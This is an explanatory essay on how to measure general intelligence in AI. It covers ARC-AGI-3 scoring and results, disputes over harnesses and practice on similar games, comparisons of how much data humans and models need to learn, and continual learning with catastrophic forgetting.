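Progress on the test was slow for a long time. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly improved the results. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by training further on each puzzle's own examples during the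 test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made the breakthrough.

ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025. It has the same format as the older test, but each puzzle involves several rules or steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the older puzzles. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that an average person scored 60 per cent. The winning program in that year's competition scored 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

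The foundation also gives a human score of 100 per cent for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this means only that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved the whole set that the foundation uses to rank AI systems.

### Games without instructions

By the foundation's definition, an AGI can learn every skill that people can learn, just as efficiently. Grid puzzles test only part of this, because the solver starts with all the evidence. A new employee has to find out what she needs to know, and often what her manager wants. The foundation therefore built ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, out of games in which the player has to gather information and work out the goal.

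There are 135 games, and only 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell. AI systems are told that this is a game and the goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer sees only coloured cells. She presses a key, one of the cells moves, and she guesses that she controls it. A few more moves show her which cells are walls, and eventually she reaches a place that ends the level. The guards add rules of combat, and a safe route can become unsafe as the patrols move. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists thirteen people who tried tu93, nine of whom finished all nine levels.

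The designers tried to ensure that players have to learn something. A program that presses keys at random for a million moves must not win any level after the first, which is deliberately easy. To check that a new game differs enough from an older one, the designers ask whether a single program that plays both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games probably share too much.

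### Counting moves against people

Some players will finish a game after trying nearly everything, while others will quickly see how it works. ARC-AGI-3 separates them by action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people make when they first meet the game. For each completed level,

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

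where h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of moves. If the baseline is 18 moves and the system takes 24, it scores (18/24)², or 56 per cent. If it takes 36, it scores 25 per cent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought that half marks were too generous for someone who needs twice as many moves. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115 per cent as the maximum.)

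Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. If a system matches the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game and takes twice as many moves on the last, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 79 per cent. If it doesn't finish the last level, it gets 71 per cent. The final score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a system scores at least 4 per cent on any level it finishes.

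The baseline comes from about ten members of the public per game, who each play it once at a test centre in San Francisco. At first, h was the number of moves the second-best player made on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that on 14 April 2026 h became the median player's number of moves, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100 to 115 per cent. The foundation had found a level where one unlucky choice at the start ruled out the best result, so the old baseline partly measured luck. It had also seen players easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100 per cent overall. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

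The "median player" is the median among those who completed the level, and many people didn't. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent). Only two of the twelve people who tried the game sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people have solved each one. A typical member of the public would score far below 100 per cent.

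momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, raises a related problem, which is that the baseline may be close to the fewest possible moves in one game and far from it in another. The same score can then mean brilliant play in the first game and ordinary play in the second.

### From half a per cent to 99.9

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, GPT-5.4 0.20 per cent and Grok 4.20 0.10 per cent. These scores are for 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

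A much simpler program had scored 12.58 per cent the year before, in a competition on an early version of the test. It learned to predict which moves would change the screen, then tried many of them. The games and rules were different, so the score isn't comparable with the later ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the competition allowed up to 96,000 moves in a game. With that many moves, a person could also find many solutions by chance.

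In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the semi-private games with two harnesses and six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
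| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Both figures come from the run that scored 98.6 per cent, not the one that scored 99.9 per cent. The score hardly reflects this lead, because a system only has to match the baseline on every level to get full marks for a game.

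Before launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even if machines learned to finish the games, they would need far more exploration than people. This is still true of programs that rely on brute force. But ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If that pattern holds, counting moves as well as finished levels adds less information than the designers hoped, at least for the strongest models.

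Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. In one game it developed a shorthand in which "extend8 to3" meant lengthening a mechanism of colour 8 to three units, and it wrote out whole plans in this shorthand before making a move.

### Which harness counts

The two columns of the table differ in what information Astra kept between moves. In the Standard harness, a model receives the new screen and the notes it wrote, but not the reasoning behind its last move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the older parts when the record gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

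OpenAI had complained about this before Astra existed. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Scores tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. On the public game cd82, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the new settings. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 also finished it.

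ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it treats every company's model the same way, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. It also provides all the information needed to win, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future AGI. The foundation has good reason to distrust more elaborate harnesses, because much of the intelligence behind a high score can come from the researchers who built the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, tr87, it raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on bp35 the model scored 0 per cent with or without it.

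This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and compressing a long record are general features that OpenAI offers developers for any task, and they contain no hints about the games. People in the test centre could also remember what they had just been thinking. So 99.9 per cent is the better measure of whether the system can learn these games as efficiently as people do, and 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, as EconoTimes noted. ARC Prize, which had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, now reports both.

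Even the lower figure is a huge improvement on March, but it is harder to interpret. A system would score about 63 per cent if it finished every level with 26 per cent more moves than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline but failed many of the later levels.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested did not have even a scratch pad.

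There is also a dispute about what the early scores measured. Models usually receive the screen as a grid of numbers, which a person would find very hard to read. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, "not planning", governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 could do well on the same input with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process the screens with code, which may have been the help it needed to perceive them. If so, some of the rise since March came from better perception rather than better learning.

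### Practice on similar games

The most serious objection is that developers can still produce the skill through massive amounts of training, even without access to the hidden puzzles. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions that worked, repeating this for millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle is then only slightly different from something in its training.

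The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model had seen plenty of ARC material, but not how much the material helped.

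Researchers at Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million weights on nothing but ARC puzzles. After about four hours on a single chip, it solved 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set, with two attempts allowed per puzzle. The same approach reached only 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call that model generally intelligent, so a specialised system can score high on ARC-AGI-1 through practice.

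ARC-AGI-3 has better defences, because there are only 25 public games to copy and the designers made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different. But the games show when a player has won, so a developer can generate imitations and let a model practise on them without any human marking. The foundation says it wants to discount scores from systems prepared in this way, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Astra's efficiency comes from learning during the game and how much comes from practice on similar games.

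The people in the test centre also brought prior knowledge. Many must have played video games, and someone who has will try the arrow keys first and expect the second level to be harder. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, made the same point about machines when he argued that Pokémon is a poor test because the models' training data already included material about it, as AI Engineer reports. A fair comparison would have to include what both the people and the models learned before the test, which for a model is an enormous amount.

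### What counting moves leaves out

The foundation intended action efficiency to stand for several resources, including data, time and computing. It measures computing poorly because it doesn't count thinking, so a system could reason for a day before each move without lowering its score.

Astra's best run cost about 340 dollars a game, if the totals in the table cover one attempt at each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly 13 dollars for each game they tried and another 5 for each one they finished. At the success rate for the public games, that is about 35 dollars per finished game, or a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize suggests that the cost of the brain's energy might be a closer comparison, and estimates it at 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session. But this exaggerates the gap, because Astra's commercial price also covers chips and staff, while the brain's figure covers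 only energy.

Chollet's formula has no term for money or computing, so an expensive system can still be a very efficient learner in his sense. But for an employer, paying 340 dollars for a system to learn something that takes a person eight minutes would be a poor bargain. The table suggests that the price may fall as models improve. With either harness, Astra's cheapest run was the one that used the most reasoning, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

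Another limitation is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who presses a key once has learned what it does there. In an office, a late invoice might mean that the supplier has changed its habits or that someone was ill, and a worker can learn which only through more experience. The games also have a definite end. A bookkeeper who has found every error in the accounts gets no signal that none are left, and part of her skill is deciding when to stop looking.

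ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but doesn't call Astra an AGI. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format with fixed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It adds that, at launch, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI. This fits its definition of AGI, which requires the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can. An agent that learns short puzzle games as efficiently as people do might still learn bookkeeping or Portuguese much less efficiently.

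### A target that moves

Some readers will suspect that no score would ever be enough. ARC-AGI-2 came out soon after models began to do well on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop, describes a plan for yearly releases up to a fifth version. The foundation openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target.

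Long before ARC, the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck observed that every time a computer managed something new, such as a good game of checkers, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. In 2019 Chollet argued that the critics were right, because the earlier successes had shown only skill. He can defend the ARC series in a similar way, since his definition of intelligence has not changed and each new test removes a way of scoring well without meeting it.

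That is a fair defence of replacing ARC-AGI-1, which a tiny specialised model can nearly master. It is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize objects that the test was too narrow, not that Astra took a shortcut. Replacing a test for that reason is fine, but it means that no single test can prove AGI, only rule it out. The same is true of the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues want. The series could still end in a positive verdict if its designers searched hard for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines and repeatedly found none, though they haven't said how long they would have to search.

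Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the theme of ARC-AGI-4 is open-ended innovation, but that it has no official release material yet. ARC Prize says only that it is exploring how to test such innovation and recursive self-improvement.

Either theme would make it hard to keep the series' rule that ordinary people can do the tasks without training. Ten members of the public can learn a maze game in twenty minutes, but few people ever make an important discovery, and no one has redesigned their own brain. The designers could keep their human baseline by choosing small inventions, such as a new use for a set of simple parts. If they choose problems that most people would fail, a machine that also fails them may still learn as well as an ordinary person.

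## How much experience people and machines need to learn

In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), Yann LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers with billions of hours of training data still have no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that needs no human help in any conditions. He was replying to Elon Musk. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. LeCun had used the same driving example in 2024, when Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported his view that AI systems smarter than people could learn to drive in under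 a day.

Someone answered that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". Before her first lesson, she can already judge distances, she expects a child to run after a ball, and she has spent hundreds of hours as a passenger. The lessons mostly add pedals, mirrors and traffic rules. This answer removes much of the gap, but not all of it. A billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours, and still 10,000 times as long as the roughly 100,000 hours she has been awake in her life. (LeCun's figure is loose, since developers don't train on every hour they record, and much of it must be uneventful motorway driving.)

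LeCun's comparison also confuses how fast a driver learns with how well she drives afterward. A driver with 20 hours of practice doesn't meet the level-5 standard either, since few parents would let their daughter drive over a mountain pass in a snowstorm with so little experience. Another reply to his post pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying customers.

### Counting words

Experience with language is easier to measure than experience with driving, because researchers can record what children hear and developers sometimes publish how much text they train their models on. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate that children hear 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure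 a day. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total by age 13 at about 100 million, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Estimates of the child's total vary, so the ratio could be between about 120,000 and 490,000. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that children hear 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need more than two million years to hear 25 trillion words.

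But a calculation by LeCun himself suggests that young children learn from a lot of data, if bytes are the right unit. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her eyes send about 2 megabytes a second to her brain. That comes to roughly 100 terabytes, compared with about 60 for a language model trained on 20 trillion tokens. He concludes that text is a poor substitute for experience of the physical world.

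Bytes are probably the wrong unit, because one second of looking at a kitchen is almost identical to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, from far fewer bytes. Counting words leaves out too much, such as the cup that the parent is pointing at. A fair comparison needs to measure how much the learner could have learned from the experience, and neither unit does this.

The ratio of 250,000 also compares learners with very different skills. DeepSeek's models can write programs and answer questions about chemistry, which most 13-year-olds can't. To find out how much data a particular skill requires, researchers have to hold the skill constant and measure the data needed to reach it, or hold the data constant and measure the skill that results.

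### Training on a child's share

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers set the larger limit by rounding up an estimate that children hear 24 to 84 million words by age 12. They also wrote that large language models typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children, a gap that has grown considerably since.

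One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are lost" and "The keys to the shed is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent.

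These results suggest that models can learn basic grammar from a tiny fraction of the text that developers now use. GPT-2, an older design that predicts the next word, scores 75 per cent when researchers train it on 100 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 74 per cent for a next-word model of similar size that had processed the equivalent of 230 billion words. The extra text must have taught the second model many other things that this score doesn't measure.

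Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first "is" would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for short sentences, but children settle on the right one. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and increasing the data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help.

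The third round, in 2025, limited entrants to ten passes through their text, because no child hears the same 100 million words dozens of times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on language tasks. The best entry averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. Some models matched a 70-billion-weight Llama model on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. Putting easy text before hard text was again the most popular idea, but changes to the model's design or training objective worked better.

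*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 round. In the 100-million-word English track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported the highest score so far on a test of basic knowledge about the world, 59.5 per cent, when guessing would earn about 50. A small amount of text is presumably a poor source for what children learn by handling things.

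Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale data, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues stress how far the models still fall short. They also found that models trained on speech to children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on Wikipedia, and take this as a sign that children and models learn differently. Both assessments seem right, but about different parts of grammar. The word limit is also less strict than it looks, because a third of the text for the winning GPT-BERT came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that had learned from far more text.

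### Children speed up

A single ratio hides a change in how quickly children learn. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In simplified form, his model is

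$$\frac{P}{1-P} = c\,t^{\kappa}$$

where P is the probability that a child of age t says a particular word, and c depends on the child and the word. If κ were 1, the odds of saying a word would grow in proportion to age, as if every hour of listening counted equally. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. With the lowest of these, the odds rise about 21-fold between 18 and 24 months, whereas with a κ of 1 they would rise by only a third.

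He then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children and found a κ of about 1. Each new batch of text brought the same proportional gain as the one before.

If experience reduces how much is needed for later learning, the teenager's 17 years matter even more than their length suggests. But Frank's κ for children measures growth with age, so it includes what children gain from words they already know, better pronunciation, and any improvement in memory and processing speed as the brain matures. His study doesn't separate these causes, and it doesn't show whether learning speeds up in much larger models.

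### From 924 hours of play to two

Video games allow a cleaner comparison, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same time. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, uses Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, avoids hazards, and has to get inside before the temperature drops to zero. DeepMind's program DQN learned the game by trial and error from the screen and the score. After 924 hours of play, it performed less than 10 per cent as well as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. A later version beat the tester, but after its first five hours it was still playing almost at random. Two members of Lake's team watched expert play for two minutes and matched the tester within 20 minutes of practice.

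In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. It learned to predict the results of its moves and used these predictions to compare sequences of moves before choosing one. It also learned repeatedly from recordings of its own play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100, its median score was 109 and its mean was 194. These results show that machines don't always need hundreds of times more play than people to learn these games.

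The results varied widely between games, however. EfficientZero did about 14 times as well as the tester at Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. At Frostbite it did about 5 per cent as well as the tester, no better than DQN had done after 924 hours.

The researchers trained a new copy from scratch for each of the 26 games, so the copy that had mastered Breakout had no training in Pong. Lake and colleagues had pointed out that people are also flexible within a single game. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try to lose as quickly as possible, finish with exactly 300 points, or teach a friend. A program trained only to maximise the score would need new training for most of these goals. A system can therefore learn one game as fast as a person without having general ability.

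### When the clock starts

People bring a lot of knowledge to a game like Frostbite. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and dangerous objects no longer looked dangerous. When enough of these clues were removed, people needed more than 20 minutes to finish a game that otherwise took about two. EfficientZero started without any such knowledge, so it was arguably the better learner at the games where it matched the tester.

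People inherit some of what they know. Similarly, a foal can walk within hours of birth mostly because of abilities that evolved in its ancestors, not because it learns quickly. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training, people have had far more experience than any machine. Chollet's formula accounts for this by lowering a learner's score for inherited knowledge as well as for experience.

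But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. So the genome can't hold nearly as much detailed knowledge as training puts into a model. It can hold a good way of learning and some useful expectations, such as that objects still exist when out of sight. This makes evolution more like designing a model than like training it on text. People also can't have inherited knowledge of the rules of the road, though engineers did design cars and roads to suit human eyes and reactions.

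A model's initial training, or pretraining, plays the role that childhood, school and, in part, evolution play for people. Many people therefore count only the experience a model needs after pretraining. If a pretrained model learns a firm's stock codes from four examples in its input, they say it needed four examples. Similarly, an employer whose bookkeeper learns a new expense rule from three claims doesn't count her years at school.

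That is fair as long as the task is new to both. A model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, may include hundreds of similar codes, in which case the four examples only indicate which familiar pattern to use. A better test uses a language with almost no presence online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built such a test from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in Indonesia speak. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, given these as input, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Other researchers later found that almost all of such models' improvement came from the book's translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar.

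Models need a lot of data before they can learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models don't do this reliably, and cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. People seem to need much less experience to become fast learners, though a pretrained model sometimes learns just as fast.

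### If the work gets done

For common work with plentiful records, inefficient learning is mainly a cost to the developer and may not matter to someone who only wants the work done. Developers can copy software, so one long course of training can serve a huge number of users, whereas every new bookkeeper has to go to school herself. If 100 million people each use a copy of a model that has read 25 trillion words, the training comes to 250,000 words per user, which a child hears in about eight days.

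Needing many examples becomes a real limit when the data don't exist. Suppose the bookkeeper can learn to handle an unusual kind of claim from ten examples and a program needs a thousand. If the firm receives five such claims a month, she will be ready in two months and the program in nearly 17 years, and the rules will have changed by then. Extra computing can't produce the missing claims, but it can help a program learn more from each claim it has, as it did for EfficientZero.

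The developer can often collect enough examples of a rare task by pooling records. If a thousand firms each receive five of these claims a month, the developer can collect a thousand in about a week. This doesn't work if every firm has its own rules or the law forbids sharing the records. It also doesn't help with something new, such as a tax law that takes effect today, because nobody has records of returns filed under it. Simulation can supply practice where the rules are known, as in a board game, but nobody can simulate how a new tax office will interpret an ambiguous clause.

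Defenders of data-hungry systems can reply that a pretrained model doesn't start from nothing in such cases. It can read the new law, as an accountant does, and apply what it learned about older ones. The Kalamang result suggests that this can work. But defenders who argue this accept that learning from little data matters, and claim that a model can do it after pretraining. Testers can check that claim by giving people and models the same materials for a task new to both, and comparing how well they do after one, ten and a hundred examples.

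For most purposes this is a better test than counting everything a system has ever read. A definition that requires human breadth has to include sample efficiency, because people do so much work that is rare, new or private. Sample efficiency is optional if the definition requires only a fixed list of common jobs. Testers should still report the amount of pretraining data beside the score. By the standard that Joscha Bach described to Musser, a model trained on the entire internet would fail even if it then learned the expense rule from the same three claims as the bookkeeper. The extra training data would not matter to her employer, provided the model could still apply the rule the following month.

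## Learning on the job and keeping what was learned

A bookkeeper who learns a new expense rule will still know it next month, but a model with fixed weights can apply the rule then only if its harness has kept a record of it.

Testers can measure continual learning by giving new work to both an experienced copy of a system and a fresh one, and later retesting the experienced copy on its old work. Current models have almost no such ability on some measures. For example, GPT-5 received zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain score of 2025.

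### Patel's saxophone lesson

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this gap is a main reason why large companies haven't handed their office work to language models. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which is respectable for a new employee, but it didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

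Patel thinks that people who use language models can teach them only by improving their instructions. Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after her first mistake and writes instructions for the next pupil, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, because a child learns it by blowing into it, listening and adjusting.

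The analogy is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and most office work is done in words. A new bookkeeper benefits from her predecessor's handover notes. But some office skills are hard to write down, such as an editor's sense of which clip is funny. Patel found that a model could pick up some of his taste within a session. After he rewrote one bad paragraph, the model made good suggestions for the next, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

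He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though models could do many of the separate tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected such a system to have an enormous effect, because developers could combine what all its copies had learned, so it would in effect learn every job at once.

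Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's post that models and people differ only in degree here. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) does something similar. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up the research.

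Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had sounded more optimistic. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

In December 2025 Patel used the argument to criticise AI companies' spending on simulated environments, where models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. The first claim doesn't follow. Accountants learn on the job but still go to school first, because school makes the later learning faster.

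### Where a system can keep its experience

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave all of it in the model's input. This preserves an exact record, including mistakes and the reasons for each decision, until the input reaches its maximum length. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, put this limit at roughly a week of experience in early 2026. Once the input is full, the harness has to drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary. Patel noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Even with a complete record, the model may not use all of it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, found that agents relied too much on their most recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant.

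Many agents therefore write notes. After a job, the agent saves the lessons it has drawn. At the start of the next job, the harness adds these notes to the input, or searches a larger store and adds the most relevant ones. Notes can last for years, and people can read and correct them. But they leave out anything the agent didn't think worth recording, and often the evidence for its conclusions. The search can also miss a useful note, such as a warning filed under a supplier's old name.

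Wrong notes can do more harm than missing ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added to its instructions a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could at least have seen that it had tried only one combination.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, here on examples from the job. It changes the model's weights, so it can capture habits that nobody knows how to put into words, such as a preference for one kind of clip. It doesn't keep a record of individual cases, so it is a poor way to remember what a customer said on a particular day. It also needs enough examples, with reliable judgments of which are good. If each customer's model needs to learn different things, the developer has to store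 separate weights for each customer, although these can be a small set added to a shared model that stays fixed.

Developers can also update the weights while the system is working. In test-time training, software turns the current input into a training exercise, for instance by having the model predict the next part of a document, and adjusts the weights before the model continues. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps useful changes for later work. But a user's mistaken correction can change the weights before anyone has tested the result.

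Some products already learn from use in a limited sense. In 2025 Cursor described how it trained its code autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the suggestions, releasing new versions several times a day. It reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Every user gets the same model, so it learns what programmers in general accept, not how one firm likes its code. General agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork rely on saved notes and written procedures. *Continual Learning Exam* places these agents on the lowest of five tiers, where people set the rules for what a system learns and when. It also reports some signs of the next tier, where the agent decides this itself.

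### How new learning erases old

Changing a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning. A model with only two weights can illustrate how this happens. Suppose the model predicts how many days an expense claim will take to process by adding one weight if the claim includes a hotel and another if it comes from abroad. Both weights start at zero. The first training example is a hotel claim from abroad that took two days, so training raises both weights to 1, which makes the prediction correct.

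The next example is a domestic hotel claim that took three days. The foreign weight doesn't affect this prediction, so training leaves it unchanged and raises the hotel weight to 3. The model now predicts four days for a foreign hotel claim, although before this update it correctly predicted two. The model had enough capacity to fit both claims, with a hotel weight of 3 and a foreign weight of −1. Training didn't find those weights because it was correcting errors only on the newest example.

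A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, because many tasks share the same weights. Researchers demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a digit and then lost most of this ability while learning to add two. Large networks with billions of weights have the same problem.

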